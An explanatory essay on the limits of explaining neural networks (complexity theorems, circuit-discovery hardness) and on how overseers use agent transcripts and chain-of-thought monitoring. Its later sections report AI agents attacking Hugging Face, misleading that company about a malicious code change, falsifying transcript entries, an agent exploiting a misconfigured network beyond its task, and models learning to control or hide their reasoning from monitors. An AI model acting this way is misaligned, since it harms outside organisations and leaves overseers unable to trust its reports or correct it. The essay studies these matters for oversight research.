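Attribution graphs, auditing games and chess lessons each deal with a small part of what a network does. Some mathematicians and computer scientists have studied whether a short, complete explanation of a whole network can exist, and how long a computer might need to find one. Most of their theorems are sound, but they apply to fewer real situations than the papers' titles suggest.

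### More networks than explanations

One megabyte of text, which takes about 15 hours to read, is too short to uniquely describe every network the size of Llama 3.1. A megabyte holds 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 such texts. The model's 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.48 trillion bits, so they have 2^6,480,000,000,000 possible settings. If every setting had a text, each text would describe 2^6,479,992,000,000 settings on average, and no reader, human or machine, could tell which one was meant.

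Some of these settings compute the same function, because reordering the neurons in a feed-forward layer leaves the output unchanged. With 100 layers of 50,000 neurons each, there are about 2^71,000,000 possible orders, so counting equivalent settings once subtracts only 71 million from an exponent of 6.48 trillion.

Counting shows that most possible networks have no short description, but a trained network could be an exception. Nearly all settings of the weights produce gibberish, and training selects from the tiny remainder, so researchers don't have to pick out one network from all possible ones, as the counting argument requires. A long string of bits that looks patternless can also have a short description. For example, a short program can compute the first 6.48 trillion binary digits of π. A sentence or two was likewise enough to describe the small network that learned to add numbers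 on a circle, because its weights followed a pattern researchers knew.

### The shortest exact description

Kolmogorov complexity measures how short an exact description can be. For a function g, it is

K(g) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x }

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is the program's length in bits. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant. No program can compute K for every function, so nobody can simply measure it for a frontier model.

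*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this measure to prove a "complexity gap" theorem. Let f be a model and g an explanation, here meaning a simpler function that predicts the model's outputs. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of computer, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

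The theorem assumes nothing about neural networks or human minds, so it applies to any explainer. But it guarantees only that a simpler explanation makes at least one wrong prediction. Suppose a model follows a simple rule except on one secret input of 1,000 bits. For most choices of the secret, an exact description needs about 1,000 more bits than the rule alone. The rule is a much simpler explanation and is wrong on only one input in 2^1,000. That makes it excellent for most purposes, but if the secret input is a password that makes the model misbehave, the rule misses the input an auditor most needs to know about.

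Rao also tries to show that errors can be much more common. Rao considers functions that give a random yes or no for each of 2^n inputs, and states that for nearly every such function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because a text could list 60% of the answers and give the remaining inputs whichever answer is more common among them, making it right at least 80% of the time. Rao's method does support a weaker result, for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table. In any case, nobody would train a model to give random answers, because it would be useless.

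Another of Rao's results accounts for the structure in real data. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs and its output changes smoothly with them. A crude explanation could divide each input's range into ten steps and list the model's output in each resulting cell, which would take 10^1,000 entries. If the data lie near a ten-dimensional surface, about 10^10 cells would cover them. That is still far too many for a person to read, but it is an upper limit, and a cleverer description could be much shorter.

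An explanation may also only need to cover the neighbourhood of one input, as with LIME's rules. Rao proves that the best local explanation of a given complexity is never worse than the best global one. Rao also claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, but this seems to rest on a mistake. The proof divides the neighbourhood into many small regions but doesn't count the bits needed to record the model's output in each.

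A more basic problem with using Kolmogorov complexity to measure human understanding, as Rao does, is that it ignores how long a program takes to run. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so if its makers fixed the random seed and the order of every operation, its training program and the rules of chess would determine all its weights. That program is probably far shorter than the file of weights, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But people can't run AlphaZero's training in their heads, so reading the program would not have taught a grandmaster why AlphaZero retreats a bishop.

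Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The proof measures error on the worst possible input, so it doesn't rule out an explanation that is almost always right. Rao thinks Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain such a contradiction. But the article requires "sufficient transparency", which people can have without predicting every output.

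### A limit on performance plus explanation

Rao's theorem does not cover how well the model performs. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful here if a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer, to any precision.

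Let X be a request and Y a correct answer to it, both drawn from the environment. Let Q(Y|X) be the probability the model gives to that answer, and ℓ(X) the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how it responds to X. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y when given X, and E stands for the average. The theorem is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ(X) + 2 log(ℓ(X) + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

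where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The first term is small when the model performs well.

This inequality follows from an argument about compression. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and then use a standard code to write Y in about −log Q(Y|X) bits. The explanation and the encoded Y together form a program that produces Y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

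Suppose the shortest program for a typical answer takes 20,000 bits and the model's average −log Q is 5,000 bits. The explanation must then be roughly 15,000 bits long, or nearly 1,900 characters, which fits on a page. The required length can never be much greater than the answer's own length, because a program can always contain the answer word for word. The theorem therefore can't show that a complete explanation of a chatbot's one-page replies has to be longer than about a page. Suzuki and Wang point out that a single explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the one for any particular request, but this raises the minimum very little if all the answers are short. The inequality doesn't prove that a complete explanation of a frontier model has to be enormous, though it may well have to be.

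Like the complexity gap, the inequality applies to any explainer. Its only assumption about people is that they can't interpret a text that is too long. Suzuki and Wang count a large model's weights and code as a completely faithful explanation, but one far too long for a person to read.

They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only perfect explanations, so it sets no limit on one that is, say, 99% accurate.

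### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues less formally for a stronger conclusion. A full explanation of a language model would be a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s and ran on if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng infers that no such rules exist and that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

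"Expert system" has two senses in this argument. When Cheng equates readable rules with an expert system, the term covers every set of rules that people could read, but the historical evidence covers only the sets that people managed to write, mostly by asking experts what they knew. That was evidently a poor way to find the rules, but there might be better ways.

Even if no set of rules could capture everything a model does, the part left out would not necessarily be the valuable part. Researchers have traced much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, which is a useful ability. Some of the behavior that nobody has explained may be useless.

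Cheng also explains why rules should fail, using a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, in which the butcher Cook Ding cuts up an ox perfectly. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the last cut and many other factors, which all depend on each other. Cheng thinks if-then rules can't capture such continuous relationships even in principle. But physicists describe many systems of this kind with short equations, and a language model is in any case a finite file of numbers. Cheng also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model can't explain itself. This argument fails too, because the theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and a program can still print its own complete code.

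A more modest claim still holds: much expertise, whether a person's or a network's, is hard to put into rules. Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations are still valuable.

### Explanations that are hard to find

Even when a short explanation exists, a computer may take too long to find it. Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

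The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists think none exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

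*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used these ideas to compare three kinds of model that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram, a more general form of decision tree, checks one input at a time. A multilayer perceptron is a stack of layers like those in a transformer's feed-forward steps.

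| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | polynomial time | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

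Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that would remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step, and #P consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. These statements about difficulty rest on unproven assumptions like P ≠ NP.

A perceptron is easy to explain because its inputs act separately. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 5, 3 and 2 points for three yes answers and approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant with all three has 10. Removing the 5-point answer leaves 5, and removing the 3-point answer as well leaves 2, so reversing the decision takes two changes. In a multilayer perceptron, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so ranking inputs by their points doesn't work in general.

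The table matches the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models, but it shows how much work a computer has to do, not how clear a model is to people. A doctor can easily follow one path through a decision tree, even though finding the smallest set of inputs that settles the tree's decision is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues say they are not offering a definition of interpretability for people.

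### The smallest circuit

Interpretability researchers usually ask about a network's parts rather than its inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many such questions for multilayer perceptrons. One of them, Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit, is as follows.

Given a multilayer perceptron M, an input x and a whole number u no larger than the number of neurons in M, find a circuit C in M with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that there is none.

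They prove that deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete. A computer can easily check a proposed circuit by running it once and comparing the outputs. Finding one is difficult because there are so many candidates, with about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 neurons in a network of 1,000.

The proof turns an NP-complete problem into a question about a network. One example of the problem is finding four people at a party who all know each other. The network has an input neuron, one neuron for each guest, one for each pair of acquaintances, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron fires only if both guests' neurons fire, and the output neuron fires only if at least six pair neurons fire. Four people form six pairs, so a circuit of 12 neurons (one input, four guests, six pairs and one output) can reproduce the output only if its four guests all know each other. A fast way to find small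 circuits would therefore be a fast way to find such groups of any size, which would show that P = NP.

A problem can be NP-hard in general but manageable when some part of it is small. It is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if a method solves it in at most f(k) · nᶜ steps, where n is the input size, c is a constant and f is any computable function. The number of steps can then grow explosively only with k. For example, a computer can find k points that touch every line in a diagram of size n in about 2ᵏ · n steps. With 20 points and a diagram of size one million, that is about 10¹² steps, which is practical.

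Adolfi and colleagues show that, under another standard assumption, finding circuits remains hard in general even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. The network for the party problem has only four layers. A fast method also can't guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 10³⁰ cases to check. This may partly explain why some published circuits match a model on the researchers' examples but fail on others.

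*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) rules out another general shortcut, which is to replace a network with the smallest one that computes the same function. Finding the fewest neurons needed is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even when the input is a single number.

Other questions are easier. A computer can quickly find the neurons that are active for every example of a concept and inactive for every counterexample. It can also check whether a small group of neurons has backups, like the backup heads in GPT-2, by switching off every combination of neurons in the group. A group of 20 has about a million combinations.

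### How common are the hard cases?

These hardness results apply to computers, including any AI agent that tries to explain another model, and also to people if people are no better than computers at such searches. But they are about worst cases. If P ≠ NP, no method for solving an NP-hard problem is both fast and correct on every network, though many or even most networks might be easy.

For example, *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* cites a proof by Blum and Rivest that training a network is NP-complete even with two neurons in its hidden layer and one at the output. Companies still train models with trillions of weights because they need weights that work well, not the best possible ones. Someone looking for an explanation may also settle for a good one. Kevin Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 without proving that it was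 the smallest, and it reproduced most, but not all, of the behaviour they were studying.

Adolfi and colleagues think real networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they see the evidence so far as against it. Existing search methods often give conflicting results or return circuits that don't behave like the full model. These failures are a reason to doubt that hard cases are rare, though poor methods could also fail on easy problems. Their proofs against approximation concern the size of the circuit. They leave for later research whether the search gets easier when a circuit's output only has to be close to the network's, which would usually be enough for a laboratory.

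They also found a weaker goal that a computer can always reach quickly, called a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but it may also include many useless ones. The method for finding one relies on the fact that the full network works and an empty one doesn't. If the neurons are removed one after another, in any order, at some point removing a single neuron must break the behaviour. By repeatedly halving the range it searches, a computer can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 checks.

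### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers normally test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it could fail on an input just beside one they tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits that provably match the network throughout a region. They require

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of the chosen inputs

where f_G is the whole network, f_C is the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values, and δ is the largest difference they will accept. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than δ. A related check lets the activations outside the circuit vary over all the values they could take in a region, which answers the complaint that researchers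 choose the fixed values arbitrarily.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The network has six parts and outputs 1 when an odd number of them output 1. One part copies x₂, two copy x₁, two output 1 only when the inputs differ, and one always outputs 0. Each matching pair cancels out, so the network outputs x₂.

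The first five parts form a quasi-minimal circuit because removing the copy of x₂ breaks it, although the other four do nothing useful together. The copy of x₂ and both copies of x₁ form a locally minimal circuit. Removing any one part breaks it, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. One copy of x₁ and one part that compares the inputs form a subset-minimal circuit, since neither works alone. The smallest circuit is just the copy of x₂.

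Stronger guarantees require more checks. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 10 checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a million. Each check may be slow because the verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs.

The tests used standard image-recognition networks, where tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling. The method may not work on a frontier language model, which is vastly larger. A guarantee for a small region around an input also suits images better than text. Slightly changing every pixel leaves a picture looking the same, but two sentences with the same meaning may have very different token vectors, so a guarantee around one may not cover the other.

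Someone still has to interpret a guaranteed circuit, and a network may contain more than one. In the toy network, the copy of x₂ and the pair that combines x₁ with a comparison both give the right output on every input, and neither has an unnecessary part. An engineer who found only the pair would have a provably correct account of the output but might never notice that another part of the network was copying x₂.

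## Reading the records that running models leave

Someone who wants to know what a model did on one occasion may not need to understand its weights, because a running model leaves records. An agent's transcript contains its reasoning, its actions and their results, mostly in words, so a person can read it without knowing what any circuit does. But transcripts have become very long, and newer models write out less of their reasoning.

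### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers (Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt) could learn in six days on site over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

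They worked from two sets of records. One was more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that about 1,200 agents had used. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

The researchers needed all three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 80, then about 200 more. On the second visit, the researchers tested how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the researchers could find which agent wrote the message for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

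For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board and found 1,196 transcripts. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that created them, and six more to a likely author. By then they had written two drafts of their report, each based on less than half of the evidence.

### Sixty-five years of reading

OpenAI redacted the figures on how long the transcripts were, so any estimate of the reading time needs an assumption. Suppose they averaged 2 million tokens, with 0.75 words to a token. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take

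1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 7.8 million minutes

or 130,000 hours. That is 65 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. A single transcript would take 100 hours, so three people reading for 12 hours on each of the six days would have finished two. If the average were 5 million tokens, the total would be over 160 years.

A model can read the same text very quickly. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the researchers process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to go through all 2.6 billion once in six and a half minutes.

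Sixty-five years is far less than the thousands of years it would take to read a large model's weights. Sixty-five people could finish in a year, and each would learn something because sentences, unlike single weights, mean something on their own. They would still have to combine what they had read, since the agents' projects ran across hundreds of transcripts. The text was also hard to follow. The word "PHASEONE" in the messages was the name of an agent that handed out work to others, but until their last visit the researchers thought it meant a stage of some project.

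Reading a sample is enough to answer some questions. From 30 random transcripts, the researchers learned that nine of the agents had received assignments that went back to PHASEONE. But sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If three of the 1,300 transcripts contained something serious, a random sample of 30 would have about a 7% chance of including any of them, and a person would need 3,000 hours to read those 30.

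### What the analysis agents got wrong

The researchers therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or thinking about warning someone. The search for warnings found between three and six cases, and in each one the agent in the transcript briefly considered alerting a human but didn't.

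The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages would take 33 hours to read. The researchers didn't have time to read much of the output from two of the searches, one on large joint projects and the other on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

They caught several errors, some of them late. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are other errors nobody has caught.

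The summaries also tended to be too charitable. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had misled Hugging Face about a malicious change to its code, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, and gave other agents' approval of the behaviour as one reason.

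Sol was also one of the models in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The researchers didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

The researchers could check some of the analysis against known answers. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the agents estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The researchers tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from the others. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. They could check a summary of why an agent did something only by going back to the transcript, which was the work they were trying to avoid.

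The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them. As far as the researchers could tell, the agents did this only in small and obvious experiments.

The researchers think a person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They also write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Both judgements seem right. With AI, they established the order of events and traced nearly every sampled message to its author. They are still less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

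Outsiders know even less. The published analysis is 91 pages long (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI allowed it to include 30 verbatim extracts from chains of thought, while the private version had over 100.

### Why models write out their reasoning

The investigators learned a lot about the agents' motives because the transcripts included chains of thought. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their exercise was scored, not to steal the answers, which would have been hard to tell from their actions alone.

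In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that this kind of access was valuable and that companies could lose it. They called it a unique opportunity because a monitor can search reasoning in human language for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledged that a monitor would miss some misbehaviour and recommended using it alongside other methods. They also asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect this monitoring.

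Models write out their reasoning because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each layer can use what the layer below it computed for the current token and earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above. The longest chain of calculations the model can do without writing anything is therefore 61 layers long. A result from the top layers can reach the bottom ones only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. A problem that needs 200 layers of work in sequence takes at least four passes, with something written after each of the first three.

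Korbak recalls in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that researchers ten years ago expected agents to reason entirely in lists of numbers. The transformer's limited depth made this impractical for hard problems.

This limit explains only why a model has to write something. People can read what it writes because models learned from human text and so write mostly in ordinary language, but training can change that. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, discusses a chain of thought from OpenAI's o3, published in September 2025, in which the model was deciding to lie about scientific data. Every word is visible, but a reader can't tell what the record means because it contains phrases such as "synergy customizing illusions".

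A readable chain of thought can also leave things out. Penalising a model for writing bad plans in its chain of thought might teach it to stop writing them down while still carrying them out. For this reason, OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what its models write while reasoning. A model scored only on the outcome has no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of its reasoning.

### Pachocki's three reasons

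Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on chains of thought was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons.

His first reason is that models now reason while they talk to people, exchange messages with other AIs and use tools, instead of reasoning in private before they answer. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of supervision. He doesn't say how much of the decline this explains.

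His second is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' inability to do this as reassuring. The test gives a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as writing it all in lowercase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three models on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

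In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Recalling a name takes little reasoning, so this is less alarming than it looks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning that it needed for a task.

His third reason is that models can do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks this way than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. For such tasks, people can examine only the model's actions.

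OpenAI also measured how much the chain of thought gives away. In these tests, Astra does a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did, for instance whether it cheated. The score is in essence

score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags all work as cheating scores 0. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most lengths. Most of the difference came from Astra's chains of thought being shorter and often leaving out the evidence or being almost empty. The difference was much smaller where both models wrote at length.

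In two of the tests it didn't close. In one of them, the testers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Yet its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed information that Astra gave the user.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol. Astra could also have received fewer flags because it is harder to monitor, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference, since many serious violations, such as deleting data without permission, are visible in the model's actions.

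Pachocki doesn't think the decline is inevitable, and some research supports him. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. For example, if the answer is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, reasoning that points clearly to C gives a reader two bits of information, while irrelevant reasoning gives none. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one. It helped with three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. But a chain of thought can predict the answer and still give the wrong reason for it, as in the health test.

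### Running the same layers twice

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, also called looping. In a looped transformer, a token's vector passes through the same group of layers more than once before the model outputs anything.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains the technique with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model. It has 22 layers and runs through them twice, so each token gets 44 layers of computation. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model but keeps only half as many layer weights in memory. For a fixed amount of computation, the gain seems modest. In one comparison Raschka cites, looped models needed about 7% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

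Looping lets a model do more work between one written token and the next, so it could reduce the need for a chain of thought. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) wrongly describes looped models as producing only a final answer, with no written reasoning. A looped model still writes one token after another and can reason in text like any other model. Nobody can read what happens between the two passes of Nanbeige's layers, but the same is true between layers 22 and 23 of an ordinary model.

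What matters most is the total depth, which designers of looped models can increase cheaply. Raschka describes a research model from 2025 with two layers at the start, two at the end and four in the middle that can repeat. With r repetitions, its depth is

2 + 4r + 2

Eight repetitions give 36 layers of computation and 64 repetitions give 260, using the same eight layers of weights. The person running the model can choose the number of repetitions, r, after training, whereas an ordinary model's depth is fixed before training begins.

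### The dispute over Astra

Safety researchers reacted strongly to The Information's report. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if it was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt, who had just spent six days doing that, said the news might be the worst development for AI safety so far if it was true, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that stays in a model's activations.)

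OpenAI replied that it had limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, Kahn reports. Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He expected chains of thought to become less useful, but for reasons that didn't depend on architectural changes. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI said Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

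Outsiders can't check Pachocki's claim about depth, because OpenAI hasn't published the design of Astra or GPT-4. Raschka notes that the claim would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers and no looping, though he thinks some looping is likely. If the claim is accurate, it rules out the extreme case of a model that repeats its layers dozens of times and rarely needs to write out its reasoning.

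Several critics were less worried about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI chose its own limit on looping, and a competitor could choose a higher one. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report how easily others could monitor their models. OpenAI published those results for Astra, but not the design behind them.

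The evidence so far doesn't show that looping caused the decline. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, which rose during reinforcement learning. Raschka adds that more capable models have long needed fewer tokens for the same work. For example, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and few people would call Sol opaque because it uses fewer.

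Pachocki's claim that the trend doesn't depend on architecture now looks too strong. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he and his colleagues published that November, found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought, as does better pretraining. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models get more intelligent. Limiting the number of loops would address only one of the causes, since companies pursue better pretraining for its own sake.

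## What oversight requires and what it can do without

People who oversee a frontier model have to make decisions about it long before anyone can fully explain it. How much they need to understand depends on the decision. Stopping a model usually requires much less understanding than approving one.

### Stopping, correcting and approving

OpenAI can stop its research models without knowing what they are doing. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system called Control Room that cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. The cutoff isn't immediate because the servers store each permission to run for a short time before checking it again. If Control Room fails, the output also stops.

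Someone still has to decide to order a shutdown. On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a training task found a misconfigured part of OpenAI's network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If a switch could stop the job in 35 seconds, nearly all of a delay like that would be time people spent working out what was happening and whether it was serious. To work that out, they need readable records and a good idea of what the task normally looks like, but they don't need to understand the model's weights.

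Correcting a fault sometimes takes little understanding as well. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI restored the earlier weights without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. This works only if someone notices the fault, a good earlier version exists and the harm isn't permanent. Restoring old weights won't bring back a file that an agent has sent to a stranger. To keep the fault out of the next model, engineers also have to know enough about its cause to change the training.

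Executives who approve a release have to judge how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried. They can leave kernels and circuits to others, but they need to know which faults the tests could have found. For example, an executive who had asked whether users' approval could reveal flattery would have had good reason to trust OpenAI's expert testers over its user trial of GPT-4o.

Outside evaluators have to judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, which takes expertise and access to the evidence. Regulators can rely on evaluators for much of the technical detail, but they have to know what to ask for and which answers are inadequate.

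### What the laws presume

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that people understand a system. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

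All of this is knowledge of how a system behaves. Someone overseeing a recruitment tool might have to know that it underrates people with career gaps, but wouldn't have to know which weights are responsible. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This procedure doesn't require them to know how the software found the match.

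The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 applies to a frontier model only when someone uses it in a high-risk system.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. For the most capable models, this means identifying severe risks, testing for them, deciding which are acceptable and reporting to EU officials. CIO Dive notes that companies have to supply technical documentation for those officials to review. They must therefore know their own design and training methods, but they can describe what the weights do by reporting test results. Companies following the code are also expected to reduce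 the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by doing badly on purpose, but they can choose how.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are similar, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

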